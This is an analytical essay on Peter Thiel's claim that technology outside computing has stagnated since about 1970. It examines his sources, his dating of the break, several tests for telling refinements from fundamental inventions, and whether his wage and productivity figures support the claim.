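# Peter Thiel's claim that technology has stagnated since the 1960s, and the difference between refining old technologies and inventing new ones

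## What Thiel claims, and where he claims it

The stagnation thesis is the claim that technology outside computing has advanced much more slowly since about 1970 than in the century before. Its best-known advocate is the American investor Peter Thiel. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon hold related views. Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up the easy gains behind its earlier growth, and Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970 could happen only once. Cowen has acknowledged a debt to Thiel, according to *Go West, Old Man* in The New Atlantis.

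Thiel was born in Frankfurt in 1967 and moved to Cleveland with his family when he was one, according to the magazine profile *No Death no taxes*. He co-founded the payments company PayPal, the data-analysis company Palantir and the venture-capital firm Founders Fund, and he invested early in Facebook and OpenAI. He also has money in the kinds of technology he thinks society has neglected. According to Founders Fund's *What happened to the future?*, the firm's investments include the rocket maker SpaceX, and the firm's partners and staff supply about 20% of the capital it manages. In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, from 2026, he mentions investments in biotechnology and psychedelic drugs and attempts to invest in nuclear reactors. He would therefore gain if regulators and other investors came to share his view. He seems aware of how this looks. He says private companies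 could end the stagnation, and remarks that this answer "always feels like propaganda". His financial interest is a reason to check his figures, though it doesn't make his thesis false. Perhaps the most care is needed where he says that good technologies exist and only regulation holds them back.

### The texts in order

Thiel has never set out the full thesis in one place. *Thiel on Progress and Stagnation* (2020), compiled by two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Jeremy Nixon, comes closest. It runs to more than a hundred pages and collects passages from 26 essays, talks, interviews and other texts. The words are almost all Thiel's, lightly edited for clarity. Ngo and Nixon chose the headings and the order, so a remark from a 2012 debate can appear next to one from 2019 as if he had made both at the same time.

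The founding text is Thiel's essay "The End of the Future", which National Review published on 3 October 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*. Thiel starts by admitting that progress is hard to measure, because no one can master enough specialised fields to compare progress in cryptography with progress in string theory. He then goes through travel, energy, farming and medicine, finds each one disappointing, and treats computers as the exception. He next turns to incomes for indirect evidence, because economic growth is easier to measure than scientific progress. Malcolm Pollack (2011), in *Whither Hence?*, quotes the next part, where Thiel connects this stagnation to the financial crisis. He argues that credit is a claim on the future, and that lenders and home buyers took steady progress for granted and relied on growth that never came.

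The Founders Fund manifesto, *What happened to the future?*, seems to date from about the same time, since it mentions the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011. It is the source of the slogan about wanting flying cars and getting 140 characters, the old length limit of a Twitter post. Journalists often treat the manifesto as Thiel's own work, but the page ends with "Written by Bruce Gibney", and Ngo and Nixon also note that Thiel was not its main author. The authorship matters because Gibney blames venture capital for turning from transformative companies to small improvements in the late 1990s, while Thiel usually blames government and, increasingly, culture.

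Thiel blamed government for technology's slowdown in July 2012, when he debated Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, at a Fortune conference in Aspen. Barnett (2012) published the exchange unedited in *Transcript*. Thiel said the state had outlawed most work in "the world of stuff" and left engineers only computers and finance, and that finance was next. Schmidt disagreed that technology had slowed. He blamed America's economic trouble on demography, entitlement spending and bad government, and cited longer lives, new materials and cheaper computing as evidence that technology was doing well.

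Later in 2012 Thiel and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov published an article in the Financial Times, "Our dangerous illusion of tech progress". They wrote that energy, transportation, space, materials, agriculture and medicine were in relative stagnation, and that real progress in information technology had hidden this. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Future and Its Enemies* (2014), Thiel's 2014 book *Zero to One* expands on the National Review essay but draws more directly on notes by Blake Masters, who had taken Thiel's course at Stanford. Most of the book is advice on start-ups, but it adds to the stagnation claim a distinction between copying things that work and doing new things, which gave the book its title.

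In 2020 Thiel reviewed *The Decadent Society*, by the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, in *Back to the Future*, published in First Things. He agreed with Douthat about stagnation, and his main complaint was that Douthat did not press the point urgently enough. Douthat interviewed him at length for the Times in the last week of June 2025, according to The Nation (2025), which describes stagnation as a worry Thiel had held for many years. According to *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025), Thiel saw substantial progress only in digital technologies such as blockchain and AI, and blamed stagnation elsewhere on a growing fear of risk and the regulation that came with it. He restated his view a year later in the Harvard Salient interview, where he said more about universities and nuclear power.

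### What the thesis says

Thiel describes the divide as one between bits (computing and communications) and atoms (the physical technologies of energy, transport, medicine, farming and construction). In one of the conversations that Ngo and Nixon excerpt, he says Silicon Valley has been building the computer from *Star Trek*, but nobody has built the warp drive, the transporter or anything else from the show.

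Thiel states the contrast more strongly on some occasions than on others. Speaking at the Wharton business school, he said there had been "somewhat less" innovation in atoms than in bits. Against Schmidt, he said there had been "basically no progress on energy". Elsewhere he says only that he suspects progress has been slower than advertised for quite some time. His own evidence fits the milder wording, since he grants in the 2011 essay that medicine has not stalled completely and that life expectancy and grain yields are still rising. The claim worth testing is therefore that improvement outside computing continued after about 1970, but much more slowly than before.

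In the debate that Barnett published, Thiel distinguished sharply between rich countries, where his claim applies, and emerging ones. He said that China, India, Africa and Latin America had "zero need for innovation" because they could grow by copying what already worked. The United States, Western Europe and Japan had nobody left to copy, so they could grow only through new technology. Schmidt had opened with a common reply to the stagnation claim, that globalisation had lifted a couple of billion people out of poverty in twenty or thirty years. This is true, but Thiel could accept it and keep his claim, because a country that installs its first power grid has not invented anything. Most of his figures are American, though he extends the conclusion to the whole rich world.

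Thiel relies heavily on American real wages, which he takes to have been stagnant since 1973, as an indirect sign of slow technological progress. Real wages are wages corrected for changes in prices, so if pay and prices both rise by 5% in a year, real wages stay the same.

Total factor productivity is the measure economists more often use for this purpose. It is the part of the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra capital (machines, buildings) and extra labour:

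growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and that a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves about 1.3 points unexplained. Economists use that remainder as a rough proxy for technological progress, although it also includes the effects of better management, shifts between industries and measurement errors.

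### When the slowdown began

The starting date is less settled than one might expect of a claim about a break in history.

| Text | Where Thiel puts the break |
| --- | --- |
| "The End of the Future", 2011 | Hopes of the 1950s and 1960s; incomes from 1973 |
| Debate with Schmidt, 2012 | 1973 |
| Article with Kasparov, 2012 | The 1960s |
| *Zero to One*, 2014 | About 1970 |
| Conversation with Eric Weinstein, 2019 | Between 1968 and 1973 |
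| First Things review, 2020 | 1969 as the year of comparison |
| Interview with Douthat, 2025 | The 1970s |
| Harvard Salient interview, 2026 | 1967 as the year of comparison |

The date of about 1970 for *Zero to One* comes from a review in The New Atlantis, which quotes Thiel on "relentless" progress from the steam engine of the 1760s until then. The dates also vary by field. In the 2011 essay, the long rise in travel speeds reverses only in 2003, when the Concorde left service, and growth in grain yields slows from 1980.

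Some of these differences in dates are harmless, since separate industries have no reason to slow down in the same year, and "about 1970" is a fair average. But each date suggests a different cause. A break in 1973 suggests the oil shock, when the price of crude quadrupled. A break in 1968 or 1969 suggests a change of culture, and Thiel likes to point out that Woodstock began some three weeks after the moon landing. He told The Harvard Salient that the turning point for nuclear power was India's 1974 bomb, which he said showed governments that reactor technology could spread weapons. These causes would need different remedies. If the oil shock did most of the damage, cheap energy might have undone it, but a loss of nerve in the late 1960s would require something else. Thiel says that questions about causes are "over-determined", meaning that there are several sufficient explanations. He may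 well be right, but this answer also lets him avoid choosing among them.

### Slow compared with what?

Thiel uses three standards to argue that progress has been slow: what people in the 1960s hoped for, how fast things improved in earlier decades, and what society could have achieved had it behaved differently. He switches between them freely, sometimes within a paragraph, though the same technology can do badly by one standard and tolerably by another. He has judged medicine, for example, by all three.

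In the 2011 essay, Thiel says that medicine fell short of the hopes of the time, recalling that Congress promised in 1970 to defeat cancer within six years. He also cites the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, who predicted in a 1967 bestseller that Americans would be working only 147 days a year within a generation. Thiel asks his readers not to laugh but to wonder how such a widely shared expectation could have been so wrong. One answer is that it was a bad forecast. A missed prediction is evidence of a slowdown only if the prediction was sensible to begin with. Thiel half concedes this in an interview that Ngo and Nixon excerpt, when he says that jet packs may simply be a bad idea.

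Virginia Postrel (2014), in *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future*, goes further and doubts that mid-century Americans were so hopeful. In February 1961, *Time* magazine was warning that automation was destroying jobs, and at least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* concerned computers that were threatening or out of control. Her examples are good evidence against the idea that the age was confident, but weaker evidence against the idea that people expected rapid change, since anyone who fears that machines will take over most of the work must expect them to become very capable.

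Medicine looks better when judged by the pace of earlier decades. Thiel gives the life expectancy of American men as 67.1 years in 1970, 71.8 in 1990 and 75.6 in 2010. That is a gain of 4.7 years in the first two decades and 3.8 in the next two, a real but modest slowing. This is the easiest of the three standards to test because it requires no opinion about what people should have hoped for or what was possible, though it does require choosing a period. Pollack, who found the essay slightly too gloomy even for him, objected that progress should come in steps, in which a major invention opens new territory, people fill it, and growth levels off until the next one. If so, a plateau of some decades is no cause for alarm, but the objection does not dispute that progress slowed.

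Thiel's third comparison is between what happened and what might have happened. He told Schmidt that the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines in the United States, had raised the cost of a new drug to $1.3 billion, implying that a laxer agency would have led to more new drugs. In the First Things review, he lists cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, compact nuclear reactors and fusion power among the goals he considers "difficult but possible". International Center for Law & Economics' *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* associates him with those who think the stagnation was avoidable, rather than those who think nature has become harder to exploit. Thiel calls these the "nurture" and "nature" explanations respectively, and leans towards nurture, which he finds more optimistic.

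Most of his politics comes in with this standard, which is also the hardest to apply. Evidence that drug approval is slow and expensive is not by itself evidence that it prevented a cure. Progress can also fall short of this standard without slowing down. Medicine, for example, might have improved as fast after 1970 as before, but far less than better rules would have allowed.

In the 2026 interview, Thiel also claims that research has become less efficient. He says universities now produce around a hundred times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, so even if science moves as fast as it did then, the average scientist achieves 99% less. This claim is easy to confuse with his main one, but it could be true even without any stagnation.

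Thiel has not been consistent about whether technological stagnation can be judged by a number. In the 2015 Conversations with Tyler interview *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, Cowen asked him which indicator would show that the great stagnation was over. Thiel rejected the premise, saying that the future was not fixed and that whether the stagnation ended depended on what people did. In 2026 he told The Harvard Salient that anyone may measure progress by plane speeds, cancer cures or income per person, as long as they measure it by something.

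## How to tell a refinement from a fundamental advance

Thiel grants that some things outside computing have kept improving since 1970, so his claim of stagnation depends largely on whether those improvements are refinements or fundamental advances. A refinement makes an existing technology cheaper, better or more widespread without changing the principle it works by. A fundamental advance either works on a new principle or lets people do something nobody could do before. These definitions are hard to apply to actual machines.

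### Copying and refining

*Peter Thiel's The Challenge of the Future* (Thiel, 2014), a Fortune excerpt from *Zero to One*, divides progress into two kinds. Progress is horizontal when people copy something that already works, which Thiel calls going from 1 to n, and vertical when they create something new, which he calls going from 0 to 1. Someone with a typewriter makes horizontal progress by building a hundred of them and vertical progress by building a word processor. For whole countries, Thiel calls horizontal progress globalisation and vertical progress technology. He thinks the world had plenty of both from 1815 to 1914, mostly technology from the First World War until 1971, and mostly globalisation since.

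This pair leaves out much of what engineers do. Suppose a typewriter maker adds an electric motor and sells a machine that types faster. She hasn't copied anything, but her machine still works by striking an inked ribbon with a piece of metal type. Thiel writes that "any new and better way of doing things is technology", and he uses "technology" to mean vertical progress, so the electric typewriter seems to belong with the word processor. But elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Penguin Random House's *Extract* (2022) reprints, he describes going from 1 to n as "adding more of something familiar", which might also cover the electric typewriter. On either reading, the book gives no rule for separating refinement from invention. The stagnation thesis needs one, because rich countries did more in the decades after 1970 than copy the machines they already had.

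Bruce Gibney comes closer in the Founders Fund manifesto, where he contrasts transformational technologies with incremental ones. He contrasts the chip maker Intel with the online shop Pets.com, and the Concorde with the video game Pong, and he classes wind and solar power as incremental. But he uses several standards at once. He defends Amazon and Facebook against the charge of being fake technology because they solved hard technical problems. He faults energy companies for trying to be almost as good as the default product instead of so much better that customers rush to switch. He also expects real technology companies to earn durable returns. A technology can meet one of these standards and fail another. The Concorde was a very hard technical problem, but only the British and French state airlines bought it, and its engines worked on the same principle as those of slower jets.

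### Four tests

It helps to take such standards one at a time. Four of them are clear enough to use.

**A new working principle.** By this test, an advance is fundamental if it uses a new principle. W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes invention in *The structure of invention* (2007) as linking a purpose with an effect that can serve it. By a principle he means the idea of an effect in action. Inventors have to look for a new principle when existing methods cannot meet a need. A piston engine moves an aeroplane by turning a propeller, while a turbojet compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas rush out of the back. The purpose is the same but the effect is different, and Arthur gives the turbojet as an example of a radically novel technology. The test measures novelty in the physics, chemistry or biology that a device uses, not how useful the device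 is. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how finely one describes the principle. Described loosely enough, a propeller and a jet use the same principle, because both go forwards by pushing air backwards.

**An expert from the past.** This thought experiment comes from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's book *Transforming the Twentieth Century*, which the essayist Tanner Greer quotes in *Comments on the Thiel Thesis, Part I* on The Scholar's Stage. Smil imagines the best engineers of 1800 seeing the electric system of 1900, with its turbines, transformers, motors, bulbs and arc furnaces. The system was less than twenty years old, and he thinks they would have found it almost incomprehensible. He then imagines its builders, including Thomas Edison and Nikola Tesla, seeing the power grids of the late twentieth century. They would have recognised nearly every major component. Engineers from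 before 1914 would also have recognised the four-stroke car engine and the steel and concrete skyscraper.

This test measures how far knowledge has advanced between two dates, but it can miss a lot of change within a familiar design, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Greer's essay. Someone who knows ten-year-olds can understand a fifteen-year-old, since the organs are all in the same places, but that doesn't mean children stop developing between those ages.

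According to Derek Sivers's reading notes on *Zero to One* at sive.rs, Thiel's book requires a company's own technology to be at least ten times better than its closest substitute in some important dimension. Thiel offers the rule as a test of whether a company can win a monopoly, because customers tend to see anything less as a marginal improvement. He adds that the clearest way to pass is to invent something completely new. Gradual improvement can also produce a tenfold gain. A product that improves by 10% a year is about ten times better after 24 years (1.1^24 ≈ 9.85), and one that doubles in performance every two years gets there in less than seven. Because the rule measures only the size of a gain and not how it came about, the result depends on which older product one picks for the comparison.

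**The effect on how people live** is probably what most people have in mind when they call an invention important. This criterion has nothing to do with how a device works, and it is hard to apply early, because a device that few people own has had little chance to change anything.

The table applies the four tests to two technologies from before the supposed break and two from after it. In each case, the past expert is a leading specialist from fifty years before the date given.

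| Technology | New principle? | Baffling to the past expert? | Tenfold gain? | Effect on daily life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet airliner, 1952 | Yes, in the engine | Partly: turbines existed, powered aeroplanes did not | No: less than twice as fast as propeller airliners | Large |
| Transistor, 1947 | Yes | Yes: physicists discovered the electron only in 1897 | Yes, in size and power use | Very large, through other products |
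| Smartphone, 2007 | No | Hardly: radio, computers and transistors existed | Yes as a pocket computer, no as a telephone | Very large |
| mRNA vaccine, 2020 | Yes, compared with older vaccines | Hardly: biologists knew what messenger RNA does | In design time, but not in protection | Large during the pandemic |

Only the transistor passes every test, and even it cost more at first than the vacuum tube it replaced. The tests give the most conflicting results for the smartphone. Billions of people now spend hours a day on one, but it uses no new principle, and an electrical engineer of 1957 could have followed an explanation of most of its parts, though he or she probably wouldn't have believed how small they are.

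The mRNA vaccine is hard to classify as a refinement or a fundamental advance. Older vaccines train the immune system by delivering a virus or a piece of one, while an mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for the body's own cells to make the piece. Rohit Krishnan's essay *Isolated narratives of progress*, published on Strange Loop Canon, traces the steps from live virus to weakened virus, then to selected parts grown in altered baker's yeast, and finally to RNA. Each step looks new compared with the last, but all of them expose the body to a harmless sample of the disease, as Edward Jenner did against smallpox in 1796. The tenfold rule is no easier to apply. Scientists designed the mRNA Covid vaccines within days, and regulators authorised the first within a year, compared with a previous record of about four years for a new vaccine. But the closest substitute, the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine,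 used a different method and won British approval in the same month.

The jet airliner fails Thiel's own tenfold rule, even though he regards the jet age as a time when technology was going well. The manifesto's chart of travel between New York and London runs from the steamship *Great Western* through the *Lusitania*, the Zeppelin, the propeller-driven DC-4 and the Concorde to the slower Boeing 787 Dreamliner. The large gain in speed came from several smaller ones, since no craft on the chart was ten times as fast as the one before it.

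Whether computing is an exception to the slowdown also depends on which test is used. If only new principles count, much of computing since 1970 is a refinement of the transistor and the integrated circuit, so it is hardly an exception. If large gains count however they come about, computing clearly qualifies, but so would any physical technology that became ten times cheaper by small steps. Thiel praises computers because they "have improved dramatically", while part of Gibney's case against wind and solar power is that they are long-established. These are different tests, and the contrast between bits and atoms means little unless both are judged by the same test.

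### Murphy's sleepers and Mokyr's macroinventions

The physicist Tom Murphy applies one test to every technology, which is whether the breakthrough behind it came before his birth in 1970. Do the Math's *You Call this Progress?*, from 2015, argues that no major new invention had appeared in the 45 years since, a claim Murphy admits is slightly overstated. He calls computers, the internet, mobile phones and satellite navigation "substantial refinements in pre-existing gizmos". Computers were already exchanging data over local networks before he was born. GPS works out a receiver's position from the timing of radio signals, as the older LORAN system did, but uses signals sent from space instead of from the ground. The energy sources that people now call new, including solar, wind, geothermal and fuel cells, had all had working demonstrations by then. Murphy readily accepts that refinements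 can transform society.

Murphy also has a layman's version of Smil's thought experiment. One person falls asleep in 1885 and wakes in 1950 to cars, aeroplanes, radio, television and atomic bombs. Another sleeps from 1950 to 2015 and wakes to telephones without cords and computers that look like interactive televisions. Murphy thinks the first sleeper would obviously be more bewildered, and he is probably right. But he treats the two differently, calling the first a "rube" who sees magic everywhere and letting the second work out that a mobile phone must use radio waves.

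Murphy also dates inventions inconsistently, tracing modern devices to their earliest ancestors but dating older ones from when ordinary people would have encountered them. Nikolaus Otto built his four-stroke engine in 1876 and Karl Benz had a working motor car by 1885, so by the rule Murphy uses for computers, the car should not surprise his first sleeper. His claim also has exceptions. Arthur lists the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a stretch of DNA millions of times, beside radar and the turbojet as a radically novel technology, and it dates from 1983. Murphy expected such examples and said he could answer every invention from after 1950 with three from before. Perhaps he could, but he gives no rules for the count and admits to knowing little about medicine, where the polymerase chain reaction has had many of its uses.

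Economic historians have used a similar distinction for longer. Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025), separated macroinventions from microinventions in a 1990 book. A macroinvention is a radical new idea "without a clear precedent" that emerges more or less out of nothing. Microinventions are small steps that "improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques" (both definitions are quoted in Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero, *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, 2021). In a later survey of modern economic growth, Mokyr gives the water mill and the printing press as examples of macroinventions.

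Mokyr adds that the two kinds depend on each other. A macroinvention is usually of limited use until a stream of microinventions has made it reliable and cheap. Nuvolari and colleagues report that historians now generally explain the faster productivity growth that began in the early 1820s as the delayed result of macroinventions from the second half of the eighteenth century. Mokyr (2017) also argues, in *Bottom-up or top-down?*, that without radical new ideas about how nature works, even very skilled artisans refining their techniques would have run into diminishing returns. He thinks this happened in the workshops of the Middle East and South Asia.

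If the economic effect of a fundamental advance arrives decades after the invention, there is good reason to worry about a shortage of such advances even while refinement is going well. The delay also makes the causes of a slowdown harder to date. A slowdown in the 1970s could reflect a shortage of fundamental advances in the 1930s, and a shortage today might not show in the economy until much later this century.

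Historians disagree about where macroinventions come from. Mokyr originally attributed them to lucky discovery, largely independent of economic conditions. Robert Allen argued instead that high British wages made long, costly experiments with labour-saving machines worthwhile, and that outsiders to a trade were most likely to think of them. Nuvolari and colleagues tested these ideas on all 13,070 patents granted in England from 1700 to 1850. They scored each patent by how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned it, how many modern reference books on the history of technology include it, and how many biographical dictionaries and similar works include its inventor. They treated the highest scorers as macroinventions. The microinventions clustered in time and tended to follow a breakthrough, but the macroinventions did not cluster. The macroinventions also seemed to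 save labour, as Allen expected, but most came from professional engineers rather than the outsiders he had predicted.

If macroinventions still arrive so irregularly, a few decades with hardly any could be due to chance. But the patents stop in 1850, before any company had a large research laboratory. The score also measures fame, so a patent with a new principle that nobody recognized would rank as a microinvention. Researchers who study modern patents can use citations instead, but those have problems too.

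### Whether the golden age was also an age of refinement

Smil's engineers of 1900 both support and complicate Thiel's claim. In the two books that Greer draws on, Smil places most of the inventions behind modern life between 1867 and 1914, including the steam turbine, the internal combustion engine, the electric motor, the light bulb, aluminium smelting, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia. He finds only three later advances of equal importance: nuclear fission, rocketry and solid-state electronics, the family of devices that began with the transistor. Television, plastics and the gas turbine are contenders, but he sees them largely as applications of science from before the First World War. Greer, borrowing Thiel's phrase, writes that most other great inventions of the twentieth century were not "zero to one".

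This changes the comparison behind the stagnation thesis. Thiel sees two centuries of unbroken advance, while Smil sees one extraordinary burst of invention followed by a long period of improving and spreading the results. Smil discounts even the first industrial revolution. In Greer's summary, the typical Englishman of 1820 lived more like a peasant of 1500 than like an English worker of 1900. On this view, the 1950s were less an age of invention than the time when most Americans finally got what earlier generations had invented, and by the 1970s the main gains had been made.

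If so, the counterculture of the 1960s arrived about fifty years too late to have caused the shortage. Greer considers blaming the universities instead, since Smil's great inventions came before the rise of academic science, but he thinks a period like 1867 to 1914 may simply be unlikely to happen again. His main complaint is that Thiel isn't pessimistic enough. Greer says that faster planes and cures for cancer would not bring back the growth of the boom years. He thinks that would take new materials to build from, new ways to move things or new sources of energy.

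Thiel could use Smil's own list to make a fairly good reply. Smil ranks three later advances with the great ones: fission, rocketry and solid-state electronics. The first two belong to the world of atoms. Astronauts last walked on the moon in 1972, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of that decade, while solid-state electronics kept improving rapidly. A change in culture or regulation around 1970 might explain why fission and rocketry faltered when they did, though it cannot explain why the century produced only three such advances.

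Smil's dates are also open to some doubt. Michael Faraday had a simple electric motor running in 1821, so the electric motor belongs to the years after 1867 only if it is dated from its commercial success. By that standard, television and the jet airliner belong to the middle of the twentieth century. Smil also published the two books in 2005 and 2006, only about fifteen years after 1990, which left little time for the importance of an invention from that year to become clear. This last point helps Thiel's critics only a little, since the electric system astonished people within twenty years.

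Neither reply implies that refinement is a sign of stagnation. Much of the progress Thiel admires in the 1950s and 1960s came from refining and spreading older inventions, so he can't dismiss later improvements merely because they are refinements. He would have to show that refinement became slower or less useful after about 1970. That claim is more modest than the one about zero to one, but it can be checked field by field.

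### If every invention is a recombination

Other critics doubt that the distinction is real. Jochen Scholl of the University of Washington wrote *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025) in response to Thiel's 2025 interview with Ross Douthat. Scholl accuses Thiel of expecting progress to come as dramatic, physical breakthroughs. He argues that most breakthroughs recombine things that already exist. The aeroplane combined engines, aerodynamics and light materials, and the smartphone combined telephony, microprocessors, GPS and the internet. He also argues that small changes accumulate until they cross a threshold and reorder a whole system, and he counts the internet and AI as examples.

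Scholl cites Arthur in support, and much of the history supports him too. Mokyr's macroinventions are supposed to come more or less from nothing, but Johannes Gutenberg made his printing press from a screw press, goldsmiths' metal casting and an oily ink. Thiel's word processor combines a keyboard, a computer and a screen. Hardly any invention would count as a fundamental advance if the standard were "no precedent".

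Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, describes two ways in which technology grows. People combine existing building blocks into new ones, and occasionally they also turn a newly discovered phenomenon into a building block. The transistor depends on the way small impurities change how a crystal conducts electricity, an effect that no rearrangement of vacuum tubes would have produced. The smartphone, as far as one can tell, added no new phenomenon. *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* (2015) notes wide agreement that combination is a principal source of novelty, but also notes that some inventions have had few antecedents. If Arthur is right, part of the distinction between refinements and fundamental advances survives. One can still ask whether a technology brings a new effect into use or only arranges old ones, though the arrangement may matter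 more to the people who use it.

Scholl's claim about small steps is harder to refute. Over many years, successive refinements made petrol engines lighter for their power, until in 1903 the Wright brothers could build one light enough to lift an aeroplane and its pilot. The engine used no new principle, but it helped make possible something no one had done before. By that standard, a series of refinements can end in a fundamental advance. People may not know at the time that it will, so any judgement that today's improvements are only refinements is provisional.

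Not every series of refinements ends that way. Manufacturers improved the typewriter for about a century, but the word processor came out of electronics. Scholl offers no way to tell in advance which refinements are approaching a threshold. His argument also doesn't show that the pace of invention has held up. If inventors have always worked by recombination, they worked that way between 1870 and 1970 too, and they may have found fewer useful combinations since then.

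Krishnan tries to explain why that might happen for a while. He thinks progress in each industry follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and that a new curve in one industry often has to wait for advances in several others. Railways needed cheap steel, for example, and their demand for rails helped the steel industry grow. As more fields become relevant, the number of possible combinations rises, and people need longer to find the good ones. On this view, the present slowdown is a pause before people combine the necessary advances. The idea resembles Pollack's defence of plateaus, with a mechanism added. It is hard to test, because Krishnan does not say how long a pause would have to last to count against it. He concedes that any grouping of innovations will look arbitrary if the definitions are fine enough, and that his argument could fail for this reason.

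Krishnan and Scholl both use the idea of a general-purpose technology, which is economists' term for a technology, such as electricity, that spreads through most industries and prompts further invention in them. This is another test of effect, but it includes the effect on other technologies as well as on daily life. A general-purpose technology need not be new in principle, and most of its benefit comes from the refinements and complementary inventions that follow it. Krishnan thinks such technologies are rare, and names steel and electricity. Scholl thinks digital technologies already qualify and are reshaping logistics, energy use, farming and drug discovery. If he is right, Thiel's boundary between bits and atoms is misleading, because progress in computing would also be progress in everything that computers help people make. It should then raise output and pay in industries outside computing.

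## Inferring slow technology from slow wages

If digital technologies are reshaping every industry, as Scholl thinks, output and pay should rise faster. In his 2011 essay, Thiel reasoned in the other direction, using incomes as evidence about technology because progress itself is so hard to measure. Stian Westlake (2015), in *What we talk about when we talk about stagnation*, is impatient with the stagnation debate, but he too thinks it "almost impossible to prove" directly whether innovation is slowing.

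Thiel reasons that meaningful scientific and technological progress should make people more prosperous. American real wages and incomes have been broadly stagnant since 1973, so progress has probably been limited too. In the passage quoted in *Whither Hence?*, he grants that "other factors" may offset the benefits of progress and concludes only that "perhaps" there has been little of it.

How strongly stagnant wages support Thiel's claim depends on how likely wages would be to stagnate even if technology were advancing quickly. Suppose someone considers slow and fast technology equally likely, and thinks wages have a 60% chance of stagnating if technology is slow and a 30% chance if it is fast. Learning that wages have stagnated should raise her confidence in slow technology from 50% to 67%. If she puts both chances at 60%, her confidence should stay at 50%. Most of Thiel's critics are in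 effect arguing that wages are more likely to stagnate under fast technology than he supposes.

### Thiel's figures

By Thiel's account, which Ngo and Nixon reproduce, American median incomes rose by only 10% after inflation in the 38 years from 1973. Mean incomes rose by 29%, or about 0.7% a year. Benefits such as health insurance grew by about $2,600 per worker, which he counts as another 0.2% a year. Corporate profits rose from 9% to 12% of national output, which he calls significant but easy to exaggerate. He has a point, because if the whole increase came out of workers' share of income, and that share fell from 65% to 62%, pay would have ended up about 5% lower than otherwise, a loss of little more than 0.1% a year.

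By these figures, average pay and benefits grew slowly but did not stagnate. They rose by about 0.9% a year, or roughly 40% over 38 years. Thiel gets zero growth by supposing that the government underestimated inflation by 0.9 percentage points a year. He mentions the runaway cost of education and health care, and suggests taking the price of gold seriously.

Gold is a poor guide to the cost of living. Its average price fell by more than half between 1980 and 2000 while hourly pay about doubled, so American workers' pay measured in gold more than quadrupled. The best-known official inquiry into the consumer price index, by a panel of economists appointed by the Senate and known as the Boskin Commission, concluded in 1996 that the index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, mainly because it was slow to account for new goods, better quality and shoppers' switches to cheaper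 products. If that error applied to all 38 years, the median income Thiel cites rose by about two thirds instead of 10%.

The choice of index matters even without any such correction. The Federal Reserve prefers a price index for consumer spending that has tended to rise about 0.4 points a year more slowly than the consumer price index. Over 38 years, that difference would turn a gain of 10% into one of about 28%. But if the bias was just as large before 1973, correcting it would raise growth in both periods and leave the slowdown intact, so critics who appeal to mismeasured prices need to show that the error grew.

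Thiel's figure for the earlier period is harder to defend. In the debate that Barnett published, he said that wages rose "by a factor of 6" between 1932 and 1972 and called this a sixfold improvement in how people did. He did not say whether he meant money wages or purchasing power. American factory workers earned about 45 cents an hour in 1932 and about $3.80 in 1972, more than eight times as much. Consumer prices roughly tripled over the same period, so an hour's pay bought nearly three times as much. A sixfold rise in purchasing power would have required growth of 4.6% a year, but Gordon estimates that output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970.

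So Thiel seems to have compared wages before 1973, unadjusted for inflation, with inflation-adjusted wages after it. Without the adjustment, the hourly pay of ordinary private-sector workers also rose almost fivefold from 1973 to 2012, from about $4 to just under $20, but prices rose by about as much. The comparison still supports him when both periods are adjusted for inflation, because pay nearly tripled in the first and hardly changed in the second.

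### Whether computing and energy cancelled out

Thiel explains the wage figures by arguing that, to a first approximation, progress in computers and failure in energy "appear to have roughly canceled each other out". He compares the result to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice must run as fast as she can to stay in place.

A rule that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 gives a way to check this. For small changes, a sector adds to the productivity growth of the whole economy as follows:

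contribution = (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × growth in the sector's productivity

Sales here include sales to other businesses, so the shares of all sectors add up to more than 100%.

The industries that make computers, software and communications equipment have averaged about 2.5% of American output since the Second World War. If their productivity grows by 10% a year, they add about 0.25 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy. Americans' spending on energy came to about 8% of GDP in 2011. If energy technology makes no progress, it adds nothing to growth, but it doesn't offset the gain from computing either. To offset that gain, productivity in energy would have to fall by about 3% a year. After 38 years at that rate, the same workers and equipment would produce only about 30% as much energy. Some American oil fields did become harder to work, but power stations and refineries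 did not lose two thirds of their efficiency.

Higher oil prices can also reduce American incomes by increasing payments to foreign producers. Spending on imported oil rose from about 0.6% of GDP in 1973 to around 2% in 2011. Over 38 years, that is a loss of about 0.04 percentage points a year, roughly a sixth of what computing added. Hulten's rule can understate the effect of large shocks to a fuel that is hard to replace. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) found that allowing for this almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. Even three times 0.04 is only about half of computing's contribution, so the arithmetic doesn't seem to support the Red Queen image.

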